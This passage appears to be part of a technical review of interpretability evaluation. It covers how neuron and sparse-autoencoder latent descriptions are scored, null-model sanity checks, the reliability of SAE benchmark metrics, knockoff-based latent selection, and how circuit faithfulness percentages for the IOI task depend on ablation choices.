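| Fail both | Accuracy, Spearman correlation (on either kind of sample) |
| Inconclusive | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AUPRC |

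IoU divides the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and have the label by the number that do either. AUC is the AUROC of earlier sections, here using the description to predict whether the neuron is active. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The inverse versions use the neuron to predict the label.

Most failures come from rare concepts. In the simulations, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test when the neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs. For rarer neurons, the extra labels are such a small share of the data that accuracy and AUC hardly change. How the inputs are sampled matters as much as the metric's formula. On real neurons, ordinary correlation responded to extra labels 99.9% of the time, but only 60.3% when half of the sample was top examples.

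Random labels are an artificial kind of error, but the researchers got essentially the same results with real broader categories. They describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. The required drop of only 0.001 is also small enough that a metric can pass and still barely separate a good description from a bad one.

A further experiment used neurons with known meanings, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and tested whether correct descriptions scored higher than incorrect ones. Correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87 and AUPRC 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Correlation on top-and-random samples scored only 0.66. Precision, which fails a sanity check, scored almost the same as F1 (0.80 against 0.81), perhaps because few of the wrong descriptions were merely too narrow. Cosine similarity has a separate weakness, since it changes when a constant is added to every activation.

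### Scores that do not depend on the description

Even a sound metric can give a high score for the wrong reason if the test examples reveal the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such clues in fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website of described latents. For 500 latents of GPT-2 Small, the inactive examples had 3.6 marked tokens on average and the active ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838. Using the rule required knowing in advance how many marks the inactive examples had. A version without that information still scored higher than the language models on 500 new latents, with 0.902 compared to 0.844.

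Simulation data had a similar flaw. Neuronpedia's excerpts are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

The language models may not have used these clues. When Chen gave both kinds of example the same pattern of marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the score of the one original model retested changed by only −0.001. The study undermines the use of a score such as 0.84, on its own, as evidence that the description was informative, but it did not show that published rankings of latents are wrong.

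Chen's remedy is to require that the score with the real description beat every rule that ignores the description, and that the score with another unit's description not do so. On 64-token excerpts cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones.

Scores also depend on which examples happen to be chosen. van der Ben and colleagues found that simulation scores had almost no reliability across random draws of text. Detection was the most stable of their four metrics overall, but its ICC across draws was only 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B. Average scores over many latents were fairly steady, but on three of the metrics the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as chance would predict. Using a single draw to select the best-described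 units for further study may therefore be almost the same as selecting them at random.

A description score also needs a null model for the unit itself, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports high scores even for latents whose directions stayed close to their random starting values.

### Evaluating agents that do the research

Language models can now also choose the experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.1 to build an agent that explains the parts of circuits researchers had already found. For each attention head or MLP, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised the hypotheses before writing a description. It could inspect where a head attends, translate activations into likely next words, and replace a component's output with its output from another prompt. It used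 an average of 14.2 tool calls per component.

On six tasks, another model, GPT-5, compared the agent's descriptions with published human ones and judged which human description each one matched. The agent appeared competitive, but Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

The human description may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier work labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, and on 150 other texts the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

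The agent may also know the answer already. One of the tasks, indirect object identification (IOI), requires a model to complete a sentence about two people with the name that appeared only once. When asked about the IOI circuit, Claude listed specific heads and their published roles without running any experiments. For another task, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one. Neither problem was easy to see from the agent's work, which did not mention recognising IOI and did not reproduce the published results perfectly.

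To separate memory from evidence, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones:

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}$$

Performance on IOI dropped substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so the agent was using the evidence to some extent. Below 0.7, performance hardly changed, perhaps because the agent relied on memory or because it could find the pattern through the noise.

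Scoring only whether the final answer matches also ignores how the agent reached it. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and wrote its descriptions in one pass, scored about as well as the agent even though it could not test its own hypotheses. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) presents a tool that judges the process directly by checking whether an agent followed its plan and whether its results reproduce and generalise.

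*Automating interpretability with agents* also found that an agent and a one-pass system tied at describing SAE latents, this time on automatic scores. Human experts' descriptions scored lower than both, whereas OpenAI found in 2023 that humans wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Models may have improved since then, or the automatic scores may favour the way models write.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human description. It tests whether the heads that a system groups together are interchangeable. The researchers swap the weights that determine where two heads attend (KQ), and separately the weights that determine what they write to the residual stream (OV). They then measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

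$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the probabilities stay the same. A silhouette score then compares each head's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter groups.

Across five tasks, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18 and the published groups between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07. In four of the tasks, groupings with higher scores also agreed more with the published ones. This gives the measure some support, although the comparison relies on the same human analyses that the measure is meant to replace. The measure evaluates only the grouping, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly but described them all wrongly would not be penalised. Haklay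 and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

### A procedure for testing descriptions

1. Split the text by document. Use one part to write descriptions and the other to score them, and keep a different kind of text for a final test.
2. Show the describer examples from the whole range of activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations.
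3. Put random directions through the same process. Draw them from the same layer, and don't tell the describer which units are real.
4. Include difficult negative examples. These can be passages that fit the description but leave the unit inactive, or passages that activate a similar unit. Random text alone rarely exposes a description that is too broad.
5. Report precision and recall as well as F1, or use correlation on text sampled at its natural frequency. If half the test set consists of active examples, reweight the results. In the dog example, "animal" would have a precision of about 0.99 on such a set, compared with 0.10 in the full collection.
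6. Rerun the scoring with descriptions shuffled between units, and with simple rules that see only the length, position or marks of each example.
7. Repeat the scoring on several random draws and report the ICC.

If researchers generate the test examples from the description, they should also score the description on existing text. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that generated examples penalise descriptions that are too broad, while checking descriptions against examples known to activate the feature penalises those that are too narrow.

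Suppose descriptions of real neurons average an F1 of 0.60 on new text and descriptions of random directions average 0.58. The descriptions may be equally accurate for both, and a researcher could still use them to predict activations. But the scores would not be evidence that the neurons are the network's own units of meaning.

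## Testing sparse autoencoders and their benchmarks

An accurate description of an SAE latent identifies when it is active. Most people who train SAEs also want the latents to match the features the network computes with, which is a stronger requirement. Nobody has a list of those features for a language model, so the usual metrics measure other properties that are expected to accompany a match. Results from null models and from artificial data with known features both suggest that this connection is weaker than many researchers had assumed.

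### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE takes an activation vector x and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It produces one value for each latent, and the function σ (a ReLU in the simplest design) sets most of these values to zero. The second is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of the active latents' directions, weighted by their values, plus a constant. Training minimises

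$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\big]$$

where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. The average number of active latents per token is called L0.

Newer designs control L0 more directly. TopK keeps the k largest values for each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so k is only the average number kept per token. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activations by itself. None of these losses measures whether a latent is meaningful. Researchers hope that an SAE can reconstruct activations from a few latents only if it finds the right directions.

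### The usual metrics

The simplest metric is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

Description scores work as they do for neurons, usually through detection or fuzzing. Sparse probing picks the k latents that best separate two classes of text, such as French and non-French, and trains a probe on those latents alone. High accuracy with a small k means a few latents carry the concept.

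RAVEL tests causal editing. The researcher takes a sentence about Paris, replaces selected latents with their values for Tokyo, and has the model continue the sentence. The cause score measures whether the intended attribute changes (the country changes from France to Japan), and the isolation score measures whether other attributes stay the same (the language is still French). The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

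Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as a profession probe trained on data in which all the doctors are men, so that it can use gender as a shortcut. The researcher ablates the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy gap to an unbiased probe disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each of several professions. It ablates the N latents whose removal most damages one probe, then subtracts the average damage to the other probes from the damage to that one.

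SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for SAEs, includes all of these metrics.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

The first null model is a randomised language model on which an SAE is trained as usual. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. Another did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, and a third used Pythia's weights from before training.

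They also needed a control that should fail, so they kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred. Two occurrences of "cat", for example, had unrelated embeddings. A Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, and the main score was the AUROC for fuzzing.

On the largest Pythia model, description scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near chance. The trained and randomised models were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. Description scores differed more between trained and randomised versions of small models such as Pythia-70M. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that these scores separate trained from random single-layer transformers.

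The descriptions of the random models' latents can be correct, because the input words can still be identified from the activations, as with the random BERT. For example, an SAE can have a latent that is active only on "the", and a language model can describe it correctly. The high score is a false positive when a researcher takes it as evidence of something the transformer learned.

Heap and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why random networks give SAEs so much to find. Suppose the input is already a sparse combination of features, x = Dz plus noise, where the columns of D are the feature directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

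$$Wx = (WD)z + W\cdot\text{noise}$$

which is again a sparse combination, with the same z and new directions. Their experiments with small random networks suggest that such networks may even make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which of the two effects matters more in transformers.

A simple measure did reveal a difference. For each latent, they computed how its activation was spread over distinct tokens:

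$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, counted over its top examples. A latent that is active on only one token has H = 0. In the trained models H rose from layer to layer, whereas in the randomised ones it tended to stay low, as one would expect from latents that detect single words. High entropy isn't a sign of quality in itself, though, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy.

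Some of the overlap may come from the scoring procedure. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks replied that they accepted the results but attributed them partly to the pipeline that wrote and scored the descriptions.

The null model also produces a very different result when researchers know what the network should represent. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues of a transformer trained on chess moves. The researchers could reconstruct the board from the best SAE's latents with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for an SAE on a random transformer. This score still needed a control, because at layer 1, where probes find little information about the board, reconstruction scored 0.52 until the researchers excluded pieces still on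 their starting squares, which lowered it to 0.01.

Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its meaningful units are often rare words, which are sparse before any network processes them. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. Heap and colleagues claim that an average description score can't show that SAEs learn something from trained transformers, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

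### SAEs with frozen parts

The second null model keeps the trained transformer and restricts what the SAE can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder and the biases learn.
- **Frozen encoder.** Random weights determine which inputs excite each latent, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
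- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.

In the paper's main figures, the baselines have a description score of 0.87 and trained SAEs have 0.90. The corresponding scores are 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline scores do not all come from the same baseline. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

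| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline came close to the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder came closest on probing but fell far behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse.

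Freezing part of an SAE can strongly test a metric only if the metric depends on that part. Sparse probing and description scores use the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, and the encoder was still trained in the frozen-decoder baseline. The frozen encoder is the more relevant null for these metrics, and it did clearly worse, scoring 0.638 on probing, with only about 30% of its latents having a description score above 0.7. Editing writes the changed latents back into the model through the decoder, so the frozen decoder is a relevant null for editing, and it also did clearly worse.

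The remaining result to explain is the soft-frozen decoder's success at editing. The paper calls the changes its limit permits "vanishingly small", and puts the chance that an arbitrary feature lies within any latent's permitted range below 10⁻³¹⁵. But this calculation covers only features that a latent could match with a cosine of 0.8. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a latent at the limit can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. That is far above the cosine of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so the latents have room to learn a great deal.

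A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers the highest possible cosine with a perpendicular feature to about 0.31. Explained variance then fell to 0.691, but editing fell only to 0.681 and probing only to 0.637. The metrics therefore depend little on how far the directions can move. However, the fully frozen decoder scored only 0.554 on editing, so these results do not show that random directions would do as well.

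The statistical tests also complicate the claim of parity. With three seeds for each SAE, trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Some of the remaining gaps may be real but too small for three seeds to detect. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, which averages to 0.5, so those results provide little evidence about trained or frozen SAEs.

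Shi and colleagues conclude only that the near-parity between the baselines and trained SAEs makes a high score weaker evidence that an SAE has learned its directions. The baselines still learn thresholds, biases and at least one weight matrix, so they do not show how well an SAE could do without any learning. Shi and colleagues also point to a test by Makelov and colleagues on the IOI task, in which editing a few latents had to reproduce the effect of changing the prompt. SAEs with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse on this test than trained ones.

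*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general. It recommends that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each metric separately.

### Recovering known features

Artificial data allows a direct test because the researcher chooses the features. In the same paper, each of 3,200 features was a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features and the sparsity of the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

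In the easier setting, all 3,200 features were equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features; BatchTopK found only 3. In the harder setting, the most common features could be about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

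Explained variance can therefore be 71% at very different levels of feature recovery, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap heavily and many different sets of latents can approximate the same data point. This is non-identifiability in practice, although TopK's success in the easier setting shows that the data contained enough information to find the features.

The recovery rates don't transfer directly to language models. The artificial features are independent, whereas real ones presumably co-occur. The artificial data also has more active features relative to its dimensions, with 20 in 100, compared with 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions for the Gemma SAEs. The paper argues that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, but a lower ratio of active features to dimensions could make it easier.

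TopK's advantage is also hard to interpret. On Gemma, frozen versions of TopK scored close to the trained version on the usual metrics, and the paper takes this as a sign that TopK's good recovery was an artefact of the simple data. But the paper also showed that these metrics are poor at detecting recovery. TopK also matched the true directions best on SynthSAEBench, a more structured artificial dataset. At k = 20, the average cosine between each feature and its closest latent was 0.644 for TopK and 0.309 to 0.441 for the other designs.

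### How much a score changes between runs

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests whether SAEBench scores are repeatable, improve as an SAE trains, and agree with known features. The first test ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on one SAE with about 65,000 latents from Gemma 2 2B. The SAE never changed, so any variation came from the metric. "Sae-probes" in the table is a version of sparse probing based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

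| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Description score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is the smallest gap between two SAEs, each scored once, that counts as significant at the 5% level:

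$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

where s is the standard deviation over seeds. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The factor 2.78 replaces the familiar 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

Suppose SAE A has a description score of 0.839 and SAE B has 0.850. The gap of 0.011 is below 3.93 × 0.004 = 0.016, so the researcher can't yet say that B is better. If the researcher scores each SAE with S seeds and averages the results, the threshold becomes

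$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

The threshold is about 2.3s for three seeds and 1.5s for five. (Chanin's paper gives 1.6s and 1.0s because it leaves out the √2 in its own formula.) With three seeds each and the same s, the threshold is about 0.009, so a gap of 0.011 would be enough.

The same reasoning applies to the frozen baselines' description score of 0.87 against 0.90. Each score came from a single run with 200 latents. When Chanin scored 200 latents instead of the usual 1,000, the standard deviation was 0.010, which implies a threshold of about 0.04 or more. The pipelines differ, so this is only a rough guide, but a gap of 0.03 could easily be noise. The real difference could also be twice that size, so the result doesn't establish that the two are equal.

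Passing this threshold shows that one SAE scores higher than another, but not that its design is better, because retraining the same design gives a different SAE. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between variants by more than the noise from seeds and checkpoints. These were the four reconstruction scores, RAVEL disentanglement, and sae-probes with one and five latents. On several others, including the usual SCR setting, the best variant was different for each training seed.

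### Why SCR and TPP fail

Chanin also followed four SAEs of clearly different designs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. With 500 ablated latents, SCR and TPP both got worse as training went on. SCR also fell at its usual setting of 10 latents for two of the four SAEs. These declines are not conclusive, and are weaker evidence than the results from artificial data, because an SAE could reconstruct better while separating concepts less well.

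Chanin had helped develop SynthSAEBench and used it for that test. Its activations combine 16,384 known features, some of which can occur only when a broader "parent" feature does. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, so they had room for only the most common features. One measure of their true quality pairs each latent with a feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The rank correlations between this measure and the benchmark scores were as follows.

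| Score | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

SCR with 10 latents looks reasonable except in how it scored Chanin's oracle, an SAE built by hand from the exact directions and values of the 4,096 most common features. The oracle ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though it contained every feature used in the SCR tasks. One likely cause is the fixed number of ablations. The oracle holds a simple spurious feature in a single latent, so the other nine ablations can't remove any more of the bias and may delete something the probe needs. An SAE that spreads the feature over ten latents would be penalised less. This would also explain why better SAEs scored lower when 50 or more latents were ablated.

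SCR was also sensitive to changes in the data and in how the probe was trained. Its correlation with true quality at the usual setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across four versions of the artificial data, although three of those versions had only five trained SAEs each. The correlation dropped from 0.79 to 0.54 when Chanin raised the probe's training batch size from 16 to 64.

TPP had almost no correlation with true quality at its usual setting of 10 latents. It correlated better (0.42) on features that the SAEs had no room for, where a good metric should show no relationship. At 500 latents, its correlation with matched directions rose to 0.60, but its correlation with a second measure of quality, how accurately latents fire when their features are present, was −0.49. Shi and colleagues point out that the same probes are used to choose the latents to ablate and to measure the damage, and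 this circularity may contribute to these results. TPP is also very noisy, with a standard deviation of 39% of its mean at the usual setting. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

### Why sae-probes does best, and what it misses

Sae-probes uses 113 datasets, compared with 5 in default sparse probing, and chooses the penalty on the probe's weights by cross-validation. Using more datasets reduces the influence of any single one, and cross-validation makes the result depend less on one arbitrary setting. For each score, Chanin calculated the ratio of the differences between the four SAEs to the fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for default sparse probing and 1.8 for description scores. It was 14.2 for reconstruction error, but the synthetic tests showed that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right features.

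Chanin made two damaged versions of a Gemma SAE that show what the metrics miss. The first had a shuffled decoder, so every latent kept its activations but received another latent's direction. The second had random weights throughout and a threshold that kept the original L0.

| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
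| Description score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sae-probes, sparse probing and description scores cannot detect a useless decoder, so researchers who plan to steer a model along a latent's direction should not rely on them alone. RAVEL disentanglement detects a useless decoder and has little noise, but it needs a real language model to edit, so researchers cannot check it against artificial features. The fair baseline for sae-probes is the random SAE's 0.745, not the 0.5 expected from guessing.

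Default sparse probing scores also hit a ceiling. Probes on 16 latents identified single features with more than 99% accuracy for nearly every SAE in the artificial test, even though the SAEs' average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On harder tasks, such as detecting a combination of features, probing scores correlated with true quality at up to 0.87.

### Knockoffs for choosing latents

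Benchmarks score a whole SAE, but researchers often want to know which latents relate to one concept. When they test tens of thousands of latents, they can limit false positives with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure or with model-X knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same statistical relationships with the other latents but no information of its own about the label. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to sentiment in film reviews, using an SAE on layer 3 of Pythia-70M.

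1. Reduce the number of latents. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of 32,768, without looking at the labels, and recorded them on 4,096 sentences.
2. Generate a knockoff for each latent from the latents' means and covariances.
3. Train one classifier on all 1,024 variables, real and artificial. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.
4. For each latent j, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the real latent's weight:

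$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

5. Select every latent with W_j ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold t that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\max(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \geq t\})} \leq q$$

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it and its knockoff are equally useful to the classifier, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W_j at or below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant latents have W_j at or above t. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. At most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower, because with 12 the ratio would be (1 + 12)/129, or about 0.101, which exceeds q. If the assumptions hold, at most about 13 of the 129 should be false discoveries on average.

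The guarantee depends on two conditions. The first is that the knockoffs must be independent of the label given the real latents, which is easy to ensure because the researcher generates them without using the label. The second is harder to meet: swapping any set of latents with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the latents followed a Gaussian distribution, but SAE latents are zero on most inputs and never negative in the usual designs. One of the highest-ranked latents was active on only 5.2% of sentences. A Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero, so it is easy to tell apart from the real latent. The 10% limit is therefore an approximation and might not hold.

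A researcher can check the knockoffs by training a classifier to distinguish them from real latents, and can repeat the selection with new knockoffs, since each draw is random. Strong correlations between latents force each knockoff to be almost identical to the original, which leaves little power to detect a real effect.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the examined latents carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because the method tests whether a latent adds information beyond all the others. It may reject two latents that both track praise because each makes the other redundant, and it may also miss weak effects. The reported 5.4-fold gap in W between selected and rejected latents doesn't independently support the conclusion, because the method selected latents for having a high W. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative values as a sign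 of misleading latents, but under the method's assumptions, irrelevant latents produce negative values by chance.

Selection also doesn't show that a latent is "real" in the sense of the paper's title. Knockoffs guard against coincidence in a large search, but a latent that tracked only the length of a review could pass, just as a length probe can pass the shuffled-label test. A researcher still has to intervene on a selected latent to find out whether Pythia uses it to judge sentiment.

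## Measuring how faithful a circuit is

A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that remains after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. They usually report it as one percentage, which depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit.

### Running a circuit alone

Circuit researchers treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. Every component can read what earlier ones added to the residual stream, so an edge runs from each node to every later one. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, counts 32,491 edges in it. The count is so high because each head has three separate inputs (its queries, keys and values).

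A circuit is a subset of the network's nodes or edges. It can't run alone because each component still needs an input, so researchers run the whole network and replace the activations outside the circuit with values meant to carry no information about the task.

The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the unrepeated name, "Mary". The usual score m is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the number a model assigns to a token before converting these numbers into probabilities.

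Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything ablated. Suppose the average logit difference is 2.6 for the circuit, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 3.0 for the full model. Faithfulness is then 2.4/2.8, or about 0.86.

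A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means its logit difference equals the full model's. Values can fall outside this range. For example, a circuit that leaves out heads that normally lower the right name's logit can have a larger logit difference than the full model. The ratio becomes meaningless when the full model can't do the task, because the denominator is then close to zero. GPT-2 Small, for example, gets 92% of MIB's IOI prompts right but only 6% of its multiple-choice questions.

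### Six choices in every ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that define an ablation. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or sparse features |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
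| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, or the value from another prompt |
| Token positions | Every position, or only positions outside the circuit |
| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it in a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything else |

Replacing a node's output changes the input to every later component, while replacing an edge changes the input to only one. Ablating whole paths is more precise still, but it is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

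Zero is the simplest replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Adding noise to the token embeddings can also push the network far from its normal activations. Mean ablation uses a component's average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its value on one other prompt. Both remove only information that varies between prompts, so if every prompt calls for a name, the replacement value still carries the information that a name comes next.

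A circuit can be tested in four ways, by ablating or restoring activations either inside the circuit or outside it. In a normal run, ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything else should preserve it. In a run on a corrupted prompt, restoring the circuit's activations should bring the behaviour back, and restoring everything else should not. Preserving and restoring the behaviour both count as faithfulness, but they aren't equivalent, because restored activations can pass information to later components through edges outside the circuit. A circuit with missing edges may therefore still do well on the restoration test.

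### How the IOI circuit's 87% moves

In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for IOI in GPT-2 Small recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They ablated the nodes outside the circuit, treating each token position separately. They replaced the ablated values with means over "ABC" prompts, which use the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so no name is repeated. They divided the circuit's logit difference directly by the full model's, without subtracting the empty circuit's.

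Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and varied the procedure.

| Change | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower, though significantly so only for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the means from more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Substantially higher |

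The order of the names also mattered. Faithfulness was higher on sentences that begin "John and Mary" and continue with John than on those that begin "Mary and John".

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as edges at particular token positions, so the version that ablates edges at those positions matches their hypothesis most closely. Its median faithfulness was well above 100%. This means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does and is probably missing something that weakens this preference in GPT-2, so the score is no better than 100%.

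Averaging can hide a circuit's errors on individual prompts. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both average 2.5, even though the circuit is off by 1 on each prompt.

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

Dividing the means gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%, while averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. The first figure looks perfect even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. The second is sensitive to any prompt on which the full model barely favours one answer over the other, because the denominator is then tiny. This probably explains why a few IOI prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

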